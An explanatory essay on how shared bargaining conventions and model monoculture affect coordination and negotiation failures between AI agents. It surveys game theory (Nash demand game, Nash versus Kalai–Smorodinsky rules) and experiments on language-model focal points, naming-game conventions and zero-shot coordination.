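# Shared conventions and model monoculture in bargaining between AI agents: fewer failures, or failures that come together

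## What are shared conventions and model monoculture, and what do they do for two negotiators?

Shared conventions and model monoculture are two ways in which AI agents that negotiate with each other can be alike. A convention, such as driving on the right, is a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, even though another rule would also have worked. In a model monoculture, also called an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Agents can have either without the other. Two quite different programs may both split every surplus evenly, while two copies of one program may split it differently if they have different instructions.

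Both matter because of bargaining failure, an outcome in which parties miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal. Strikes, lawsuits and wars often look like this in hindsight. Agents that bargain for people, firms or states face the same problem, and likeness helps with it, since two agents that expect the same division will ask for amounts that fit together. The worry is about what else they have in common. A flaw in a shared rule or a shared model is present in every negotiation that uses it. (Monoculture can also do harm when every negotiation succeeds, through outcome homogenization, where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.)

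### Conventions and focal points

David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in full. A regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer in the same way if the others followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

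Lewis also required that everyone have approximately the same preferences over all the possible combinations of actions. Drivers meet this condition, but a buyer and a seller don't, since each wants a deal but they want different prices. On a strict reading, then, hardly any rule for dividing gains would count as a convention. Several critics reject the restriction. The economist Robert Sugden points to conventions of property such as "whoever already holds the thing fights for it, and the other gives way". Such a convention can establish itself in repeated play because nobody gains by departing from it alone, even though each party would prefer that the other give way. This looser sense is the useful one for negotiators. Tyler Burge amended Lewis's account in another way, arguing that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society that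 believes its own language is the only possible one. An AI agent that divides gains in a certain way out of habit from its training may be in a similar position.

How do two parties arrive at the same rule if they have never met? Thomas Schelling's answer, in 1960, was the focal point, an option that stands out to all parties, so that they can choose it without communicating. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, retell Schelling's case of two army commanders who would each rather halt than fight. A river or a ridge on the map offers an obvious place to stop. The river may leave one army with the better land, and Schelling thought that the disadvantaged commander would accept it anyway, because there is no other line at which both expect to stop. What stands out depends on background, though. Schelling's famous meeting place in New York was Grand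 Central Station, and the American Economic Association points out that it might not work for New Yorkers who never take the trains that pass through it. (Whether AI agents find the same options salient is an empirical matter of its own.)

### What two agents can share

It is easy to say that two agents "share a standard" and leave open which of four things they have in common.

The negotiators may share a *rule for dividing gains*, such as "split the surplus equally". Of the four items, only this one directly determines who gets what.

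Two negotiators may share a *protocol*, an explicit specification of how agents exchange messages, offers and commitments. It determines who speaks first, what counts as acceptance and when time runs out. Even a protocol with no rules about fairness can give one side a much larger share, because the party that makes the last credible offer usually has the advantage.

Two negotiating agents may share a *base model*, the trained model on which several agents can be built, even for different parties. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent can run on the same model with opposed instructions.

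The agents may also share *supporting software*, such as the library that calculates what a contract is worth, the service that checks identities, or the system that moves the money. This software isn't visible in the agents' conversation, but any part of it can determine whether a deal goes through.

Two agents trained the same way won't necessarily bargain the same way. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, notes that the same training procedure can produce incompatible decision rules just because of random differences in a network's starting weights. Unrelated systems can also end up with the same rule. Torges imagines a third party selling a bargaining module that the developers of such systems all install because it performs well. Their agents would then divide gains by one rule, though no one had agreed on it.

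### The Nash demand game

The mathematician John Nash published the simplest model of the problem in 1953. Two players name their demands at the same time. If the demands can both be met, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each gets what it would have had without a deal, which is zero in what follows.

Say there are 100 units to divide, and A expects B to demand 40. Then A should demand 60, because asking for 61 would leave A with nothing and asking for 59 would waste a unit. B's best reply to 60 is 40, so (60, 40) is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The same reasoning works for (50, 50), (99, 1), and every other pair that adds up to 100. Anbarci, Rong and Roy state this formally in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. Every point on the Pareto frontier, the set of divisions at which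 one side can gain only at the other's expense, is an equilibrium outcome. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides demand all 100. If B demands 100, no demand will earn A anything, so A may as well demand 100 too, and both get nothing even though neither has made a mistake.

Nash proposed a fix for this called smoothing. If the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible, asking for a little more makes breakdown slightly more likely instead of certain. As that uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the equilibria converge to a single point.

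Game theory selects a single answer only for a given kind of disturbance. Anbarci and colleagues use a different one, a small chance that an arbiter steps in and imposes one of the two incompatible demands. If the players think the arbiter is equally likely to favour either of them, the outcomes converge on Nash's point. If they think the arbiter favours player 1 with probability *q*, the outcomes converge on another point, at which *q* and 1 − *q* act as bargaining weights. In an earlier variant by Anbarci and Boyd, the chance of arbitration is fixed and set as high as it can go without destroying agreement, and the unique equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival to Nash's. Two agents can therefore do the mathematics correctly and still make incompatible demands if they assume different disturbances.

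### Two reasonable rules that do not fit together

Suppose A and B again divide 100 units, but B can use at most 50 because its warehouse is small. The feasible payoffs satisfy *a* + *b* ≤ 100 and *b* ≤ 50.

The Nash solution is the feasible pair with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Along the line *a* + *b* = 100, the product *a* × *b* is largest at 50 × 50 = 2,500. This pair is just within the cap, so the Nash solution is (50, 50).

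The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient pair at which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A must receive twice as much as B. The result is about (66.7, 33.3), two thirds of the maximum for each.

Without the cap, both rules would have given (50, 50). The cap removes only divisions that give B more than half. Nash's rule would not have chosen any of those, so its result stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result changes considerably, because the cap halves the most B could get. Either rule is defensible. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tabulates their formal properties. Both are efficient, impartial (swapping the players' names makes no difference) and independent of the units in which each side measures its payoff. Only Nash's rule has independence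 of irrelevant alternatives, which is why the cap does not affect it. Kalai–Smorodinsky instead has resource monotonicity, which means that improving the available payoffs never makes anyone worse off.

Now let each agent demand its share under its own rule.

| | B follows Nash, demands 50 | B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, demands 33.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows Nash, demands 50** | 50 and 50 | 50 and 33.3, with 16.7 wasted |
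| **A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, demands 66.7** | nothing for either | 66.7 and 33.3 |

In the bottom left cell, the demands add up to 116.7 and the deal fails. In the top right cell, the deal goes through, but 16.7 units are left unclaimed.

Suppose a share *p* of all agents follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, the rest follow Nash, and agents are paired and seated at random. A negotiation breaks down when the agent in A's seat follows Kalai–Smorodinsky (probability *p*) and the agent in B's seat follows Nash (probability 1 − *p*), so *p*(1 − *p*) of negotiations break down. If one agent in ten follows the minority rule, 9 per cent fail. The worst case is an even split, in which a quarter of negotiations fail, another quarter end in the wasteful deal, and the average loss is about 29 units of every 100. If all agents adopt the same convention, whichever it is, *p* is 0 or 1 and both kinds of loss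 disappear.

Either rule would hold once established. An agent that sits in each seat half the time and must use one rule throughout averages 50 by conforming, whichever rule the others follow. It would average only 16.7 by switching to Kalai–Smorodinsky among Nash followers, and 25 by switching to Nash among Kalai–Smorodinsky followers. Both rules are therefore self-sustaining and give the same average when shared, which is about as close as a bargaining rule gets to Lewis's picture. The Nash rule gives the higher average below the tipping point of *p* = 4/7, and Kalai–Smorodinsky does above it, so a mixed population tends somewhat towards one rule or the other if its agents can learn from their results.

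Real negotiators mostly don't alternate between A's and B's positions. If Kalai–Smorodinsky becomes the convention, a firm that is always in A's position gains 16.7 units per deal, and a firm that is always in B's position loses the same amount. Everyone wants a convention but they disagree about which one, so choosing it is also a bargaining problem.

### Why intelligence alone does not select a rule

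Torges argues that even highly capable agents may not sort this out for themselves. An agent can compute both solutions to any number of decimal places and still not know which one its counterpart will use. In Torges's example, making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis, because skill at bargaining is different from having compatible standards for what to accept. The agents can't simply negotiate beforehand over which rule to apply, because each candidate rule favours one of them. They would need a rule for choosing rules, and they would face the same problem in agreeing on that. Two agents can also reason well from different starting assumptions and reach conflicting beliefs, so that one thinks its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

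If B sees a demand for 66.7 coming and is free to respond, it should ask for 33.3, since a third of the goods is better than nothing. Torges agrees that when one party moves first and the other observes the move, the follower adapts and the two coordinate. A shared protocol that fixes the order of moves can therefore prevent many breakdowns, though it puts whoever moves second at a disadvantage. But B can't adapt this way if both commit at once, or if B has already committed to rejecting any offer it considers unfair. Such a commitment can be reasonable, since it discourages others from making unfair offers. People behave as if they had a similar policy. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, Isoni and colleagues report that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

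I think the optimist's best reply is that reasonable agents could deliberate about the axioms themselves and settle on something both can accept.

Torges accepts that this could happen but sees no guarantee that AI development will select for it. Only experiments with actual agents can settle the question.

Torges does think timing helps. Developers today can't easily tell which bargaining rule would favour their own future systems, so the choice looks to them more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. A convention is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be in A's position.

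### Agents that learned to cooperate, and still failed

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents have this problem. In their set-up, two parties train agents separately and then deploy them against each other, as two companies might. Two of their four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player.

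The remaining games have several good outcomes that suit the players differently. In a repeated, asymmetric version of "Bach or Stravinsky", two players each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach has the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A shared coin toss between the two has the highest Nash product (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert). Neither player can profit from a mismatch, so cheating can't explain any failure. In the other game, a version of the Coin Game, the players get the highest total by always collecting a joint coin together, though one of them benefits more from it. Each can also take certain coins alone.

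The researchers trained agents with two methods known to produce cooperation. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adjusts an agent based partly on how its changes will affect the other agent's learning. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy to use when the other player defects. A welfare function is a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the pair. One of those used was the sum of payoffs, and another subtracted a penalty for inequality.

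They then compared self-play, here meaning play between agents that had trained together, with cross-play between agents that had trained separately. In the games with one cooperative outcome, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly in cross-play when the two agents had the same welfare function, and sharply when they had different ones. In the bargaining Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents mistook some of their partners' attempts at a fairer split for defection and punished them.

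In that game, a sum-maximising agent in the first seat and an inequality-averse agent in the second scored 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the best result attainable under one of the welfare functions. With the seats reversed, the same two norms scored 0.92. This is probably because, as in the warehouse example, each agent claims more than the other will concede in the first arrangement and less in the second.

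These experiments also support the point about training recipes. Separate runs of LOLA that differed only by chance settled on different efficient outcomes, and the resulting agents then clashed. Some tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the sum of payoffs learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. A company with only one such agent might not know that it had learned the wrong outcome.

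To reduce the failures, Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* policies, which can play by different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of welfare functions and starts with one. When the partner's behaviour doesn't fit, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set. It punishes only if the behaviour looks like real defection. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the sum-maximiser norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.91, and making the inequality-averse agent norm-adaptive raised it to 0.69. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

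Flexibility has a drawback that the researchers regard as fundamental. An agent that accepts either norm will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. This gives an owner some reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different norms will again be in conflict. In the extreme case, each agent permanently punishes any departure from its own norm. Such an agent does well against a copy of itself, but when two with different norms meet, each eventually treats the other's norm as a departure. From then on, neither gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it.

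The agents were small networks playing two-player games. They knew each other's payoffs exactly, and people had written the list of welfare functions for them. Their knowledge of each other's payoffs makes the result more worrying, if anything, because negotiators who hide what they want would find it even harder to tell an unfamiliar norm from cheating.

### What people do with focal points

If neither reasoning nor training selects a rule, perhaps something salient can. This works very well for people when nobody cares which option they settle on, but much less well when they do care.

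Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of people to choose X or Y without communicating, and paid them only if they matched. When every match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, enough for two randomly chosen players to match 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then made the payoffs unequal. In one version, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other $6, and matching on Y did the opposite (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). The expected rate of matching fell to 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent that two people would reach by tossing coins. It was 47 per cent with $10 in place of $6, and 38 per cent with $5.10.

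Coordination failed in different ways. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than the other players were, which looks like excessive politeness, and coordination failed just as badly. Isoni and colleagues report that a later study broadly replicated the pattern, and that tripling the stakes didn't make focal points effective in the games with a conflict of interest.

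Choosing between letters involves little bargaining, and Schelling's idea fares better in a richer setting. In a 2013 experiment, Isoni and other colleagues showed two players a table with valuable discs on it and asked each to claim discs without seeing the other's claims. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games each player had one disc nearer to their own side, and in others the layout gave no such hint. The table below gives the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available.

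| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | No such hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

The hint adds nearly 38 points when the discs are worth the same, and about 2 (not a significant difference) when one is worth ten times the other. A follow-up tested whether unequal payoffs or conflict between the players could explain this. It used a game in which the same player came out ahead wherever the pair coordinated, so the payoffs were unequal but the players had nothing to disagree about. Agreement was more common there than in games with a conflict, even at payoffs of 17 and 4. It seems that people can accept inequality more easily than they can settle who should give way.

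Equality is often the focal point for dividing money, but people can disagree about what should be equal. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, pairs in effect divided 100 lottery tickets, with each player trying to win a prize of a different value. When players knew only their own prize, they commonly split the chances 50:50. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised expected winnings. Judith Mehta and colleagues produced a similar clash by dealing two players four aces between them, worth £10 if pooled. Of the players with three aces, 12 per cent demanded £7.50, in proportion to their contribution, and another 24 per cent demanded £6. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5, an equal share. If players were paired at random, those demands alone would cause about 17 in every 100 negotiations to fail.

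A history of dealing together can supply what salience doesn't, until groups with different histories meet. Fehr, in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, let separate groups establish precedents in a coordination game and then merged them, and coordination failed, as expected. (It was not a bargaining game, so the parallel is loose.)

Even a very simple protocol works better than most labels. In a two-player game with payoffs of 600 and 200 points, Russell Cooper and colleagues found that pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When that player moved first, without the other seeing the move, the figure rose to 62 per cent. When that player could instead send a single non-binding message, which made clear to both players whose preference they would follow, it rose to 96 per cent.

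Schelling expected focal points to keep their influence when people can talk. Isoni and colleagues tested this in 2014 by giving players 90 seconds to make and revise visible claims on the discs. Players now rarely failed to secure all the available money, and they then tried to make the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs influenced only who got the larger share when the shares could not be equal.

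## Do AI agents choose the same focal points and form conventions?

Two people often find the same option salient because they share a background. Developers train most language models on much the same text, and many agents are copies of one model, so one would expect AI agents to agree on focal points at least as often as people do. They do when their only goal is to choose the same option. They also form conventions, sometimes around an option that no agent preferred at the start. But copies of one model don't always share a convention, and recent agents built on different models often share one.

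### Naming the same city

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how 16 language models and 301 people in the United States answered 12 open questions, such as "name a city", "name a disease" or "name a positive number". The task had three versions, and each person did only one. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the matching version, participants earned a reward only if another participant of the same kind (person or model) gave the same answer, and in the differing version only if the other participant gave a different one. People played for a one-dollar bonus, while the models' prompts only described the reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, with no memory between answers.

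The researchers' measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn answers are the same. If one agent gives answer *r* with probability *p*ᵣ and another gives it with probability *q*ᵣ, then

agreement rate = Σ *p*ᵣ × *q*ᵣ, added up over all the answers.

Suppose that a model says Paris 80 per cent of the time and Tokyo 20 per cent. Two copies of it agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a second model has the opposite habit, its copies also agree 68 per cent of the time, but the two models agree with each other only 32 per cent of the time. (For copies, the researchers work from a sample of *N* answers in which answer *r* occurs *m*ᵣ times, and use Σ *m*ᵣ(*m*ᵣ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1), so that no answer counts as agreeing with itself.)

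These were the average agreement rates, in per cent:

| | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

In the last column, lower is better. When two copies of a model tried to avoid each other, they still collided more than a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 25 for people.

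The averages hide some odd cases. Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, agreed with its copies 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three versions, so the reward made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies less often when matching was rewarded (79 per cent) than when it was simply picking an answer (89 per cent), perhaps because it reconsidered an answer that already worked. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the 16 models at differing from its copies, at 11 per cent, but still did much worse than people.

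### Alike by default and alike on purpose

Ballestero and colleagues use *primary algorithmic monoculture* to mean similarity that exists without any incentive, as in the picking version. They call the part that responds to incentives *strategic algorithmic monoculture*. Agents become more alike when rewarded for matching and less alike when rewarded for differing.

An agent can try to match its partner by guessing which answer the partner would find salient, or by looking for an answer that some rule singles out, even if few agents would name it spontaneously. The models seem to have used the second method with the number 1, which made up 5.8 per cent of their answers when they were only picking and 78.8 per cent when they were trying to match. The letter "e", the most common in English text, was the fifth most frequent answer when they were only picking and made up half of all answers when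 they were trying to match.

Copies of a model are good at matching mostly because they already tend to choose the same answer without a reward for doing so. They agree 58 per cent of the time when simply asked to pick, and rewarding them for matching adds only 14 points, whereas people start at 14 per cent and more than double it. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because only the matching and differing prompts told them to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell to 45 per cent, which roughly doubles the increase due to the reward.

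Rewarding agents for matching raises the match rate between different models by 16 percentage points, and between copies of the same model by a similar amount. Different models match less often than copies mostly because their rate is lower before the reward is added, at 36 per cent compared with 58 per cent.

The same similarity hurts agents when they do better by differing, as when two firms screen the same applicants and would gain from independent judgements. In theory, differing is easier than matching, because a player who chooses at random among *n* options will differ from any partner with probability 1 − 1/*n* and match with probability only 1/*n*. But if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two copies given that prompt will always choose the same option.

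The models could have avoided matching more often by choosing at random. When the researchers asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose from its list at random, copies of the same model agreed 12 per cent of the time and different models 3 per cent. Without that instruction, the models mostly reasoned about choosing something obscure. That is sensible against a stranger, but two copies that both look for an obscure answer can easily choose the same one.

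Developers can also change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In all three versions of the task, a high temperature lowered agreement between copies and a low temperature raised it. Turning it up to make agents differ will therefore make them worse at matching. Even at the extreme settings, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Other adjustments had smaller effects. Assigning human personas to different models didn't help them differ from each other, and made them worse at matching. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by about two percentage points, each time in the direction that helped with the task.

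### Where cultural cues defeat the models

Even when AI agents agree with each other, the options that stand out to them may differ from those that stand out to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had already given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 however many options a question has.

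When simply told to pick an answer, the models agreed more than people did, as in the city experiment. Once the goal was to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, with the largest gaps on three of them.

Aharon and colleagues trace these failures to the cues each group used. People often converged on options with some cultural or personal meaning. The models relied more on the order of the options and on regularities in how they looked. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B, the larger of two open models from OpenAI, tended to choose whichever option was central in some sense.

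The researchers ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement, and in some cases a decline. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on an arbitrary rule such as "take the first option". The researchers had shuffled the options, so agents that saw different orders would choose different answers under that rule. An agent can't deduce a focal point from the payoffs alone, and thinking longer mainly gives it more candidate rules to choose from.

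When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat people on both sets of questions. Asking for the option most salient to humans made little difference, and neither did asking the model to work through a list of principles such as uniqueness and centrality. The models apparently already had the relevant knowledge but needed a common hint about which part of it to use.

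### How a population settles on a name

So far the agents have had one chance to agree and no history. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked at what happens when agents meet repeatedly. Their experiment uses the *naming game*, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten possible names, which were single letters. A run went like this:

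1. The program draws two agents at random. Neither agent knows that it belongs to a population or how the program chose its partner.
2. Each agent receives the ten names in a freshly shuffled order, along with a record of its last five interactions. The record shows what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got. In an agent's first interaction the record is empty.
3. Both agents choose a name without seeing the other's choice.
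4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. Otherwise, each loses 50. The result goes into both agents' records, and the program draws another pair.

The rules don't reward agreement across the whole population. At first the agents mostly fail to match, and several names are about equally popular. Then one name becomes more popular than the rest, and soon all the agents use it. Three of the four models reached consensus by about round 15, counted over the whole population. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations with 26 names to choose from also reached consensus.

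This is very close to Lewis's picture of a convention, since any of the letters would have served.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good, and different models had different favourites. In one version, agents could choose from the whole alphabet, and the population settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it. But populations also developed favourites when individual agents had none.

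Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1, using two names, Q and M. In their first interaction, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Agents that had matched almost always repeated their choice, and agents that had failed almost always switched, so choices in the second interaction were balanced too. The bias appeared in the third interaction, where M's share rose to 56 per cent. Agents that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When Q and M were swapped in that history, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. From there, agents met M more often, succeeded with it more often and repeated it, until the population settled on M.

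A developer who tested one of these agents alone, with an empty memory, would have found no preference. Developers who check a bargaining agent's first offer for bias may therefore learn little about the convention that many such agents will eventually reach.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population had settled on a name, it normally kept it indefinitely. The researchers then added a *committed minority*, a group of agents that always used the other name. If the group was large enough, everyone else switched to its name; otherwise the population stayed in a mixed state in which the committed agents kept causing mismatches.

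In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the committed group needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population for Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. The threshold was higher when the population was using a name that tended to win from a fresh start. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name that tended to lose even without any committed agents.

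The thresholds come from tests with two names in populations of identical agents, using models from 2023 and 2024. They varied so much among the four models that there is little reason to expect the same numbers from current ones. The point more likely to hold is that unanimity is not good evidence that a convention is stable. One unanimous population would keep its convention against a committed majority, while another would abandon it because of a single committed agent.

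### One light bulb with two natural meanings

Agents built by different companies usually won't have a long history with each other. Researchers call cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter *zero-shot coordination*. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine small games and found that the leading models of late 2025 were bad at it.

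Their clearest example is a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game early, which earns a point or less. If both players know that "on" means cat, or both know that it means dog, they get the full 10. Two players who have never agreed on a code should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 points.

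The researchers had five models write programs that could play both roles. They then compared self-play, where a program plays with itself, to cross-play between programs from separate runs of the same model and cross-play between programs from different models. They repeated the test after giving all the models a written rule to avoid any strategy that depends on an arbitrary convention. The table shows the average scores.

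| | Self-play | Separate runs of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared rule | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Shared written rule | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Without the rule, nearly every program used the light, and did so perfectly when paired with itself. Programs from different models did worse together than if Alice had bailed out immediately, because they had derived their codes differently. Some put the animals and the light's settings in order and matched them so that "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which put "off" first and made it mean cat. Alphabetical ordering has another weakness, which is that it depends on the language. In German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

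The column for separate runs of one model combines very different results from different models. Programs from separate runs of Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code and scored 10. Programs from separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, which means they mostly chose opposite codes. Two firms that both built on Gemini would have shared a convention without having to arrange one, but if both had built on Claude, they would have done better with no signal.

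Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself could make coordination worse. In a version where models chose each move directly instead of writing a program, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that Bob was an identical model, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it acted as if the copies had an understanding that they didn't have, and turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

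The written rule brought cross-play close to the safe score of 5, but self-play lost its perfect 10s. That is a good trade-off for a population of strangers. The same rule made results worse in other games. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points when they chose their own moves, because they worked out a code as they played. With the rule, they took the safe option every time and scored exactly 50. In a game where two players must cross a fragile bridge one after the other, players with the rule sometimes each waited for the other to go first, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. These are small examples of the worry that a shared standard suited to one situation can hold back every agent that follows it in another.

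Different models did sometimes agree without any help. In a similar game whose moves were labeled 1 or 2 and A or C, programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all paired 1 with A and 2 with C. Agreement seems to depend a good deal on whether the labels suggest one obvious pairing or two.

### Newer agents that coordinate across model families

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the same Oxford research group, reached a much more favourable result. The study used newer models and let them work for longer. Each model ran as a coding agent, with tools for writing, running and revising programs. It had up to two hours to produce a program that would cooperate with independently written partners, and it could test the program only in self-play. Every run started from scratch, and the researchers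 worded the instructions differently each time so that runs couldn't match just because they had received the same prompt.

The games were harder than Cat & Dog. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes with different information about the recipe. Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players learn from how their partner moves the cards. In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints. Each cell below shows the self-play score, then the cross-play score between separate runs. The standard training column shows results for neural networks that learned by playing with copies of themselves.

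| Game | Standard training | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2 (a layout where players must form a convention during play) | 145, −81 | 161, 155 | 174, 172 |
| Yokai (nine cards, perfect memory) | 7.5, 1.6 | 7.5, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 |
| Hanabi (two players, maximum 25) | 24.5, 15.6 | 19.7, 19.4 | 20.6, 19.5 |

The networks play very well with themselves (self-play) but very badly with networks trained separately by the same method (cross-play). The coding agents do almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. In Hanabi, specialised training methods still outperform the coding agents, scoring about 24 points in both settings.

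The result also held across model families. In all the Overcooked V2 and Yokai set-ups that Chirra and colleagues tested, programs from different models scored higher together than separate runs of the best earlier method did. The best pairing was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies. Some pairings of other models still did noticeably worse than each program did in self-play.

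Better models are a large part of why these agents succeeded where those of Hayler and colleagues had failed. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest conventionally trained system in nine of ten set-ups even when it had to write its program in one go. Weaker models in the new study had trouble. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 54 in self-play and 8 in cross-play on the Overcooked layout in the table. Revising the programs also helped, improving average cross-play over the first draft in every comparison. But the games may also be easier. Many of them last long enough for a program to notice that its partner is using a different convention and adapt, while Cat & Dog allows one signal and one guess. Chirra and colleagues didn't run Cat & Dog, but Hayler and colleagues tried newer models on it, with mixed results. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time, but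 GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11 per cent.

Whether a capable model invents private codes or avoids them also depends on the goal its developer sets. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise self-play instead, the stronger models produced programs with higher self-play scores and a wider gap between self-play and cross-play.

### A shared convention without a shared model

Hanabi provides the most direct evidence that agents can coordinate well with their own kind but poorly with others. Human players have written down a set of conventions for what each hint means, and hobbyists have built the Will-Hanabi bot, a program without a language model, to follow them. Without the written conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 12.1 with the bot and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 14.9. After the models received the document, their programs scored 20.0 and 20.3, compared with the 21.1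 that the bot scores with itself. The best of the systems trained by standard methods scored only 5.6 with the bot, although it was nearly perfect with its own kind.

So a page of rules helped these pairs more than any similarity in how the players worked internally. But the Claude Opus 4.5 programs in Cat & Dog shared a model and had no common convention. If this carries over to bargaining, firms could get much of the benefit of a standard without all buying the same model.

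Conventions only help agents that are good enough to apply them. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 13.8 in self-play without the Hanabi conventions and 1.5 with them. Agents from different companies also aren't complete strangers, because their training data overlap, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help. They doubt that memorised solutions explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts and still beat every earlier method on them. That is a fair argument against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a more general similarity in what the models tend to choose, which the city experiment measured.

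### Games without a conflict of interest

Nearly all of these games reward the players for matching or for working as a team. Even in the differing version of the city experiment, both players wanted the same thing, so neither had to accept the worse half of a deal. Crawford and colleagues found that among people, even a small conflict over which match to make is enough to spoil coordination.

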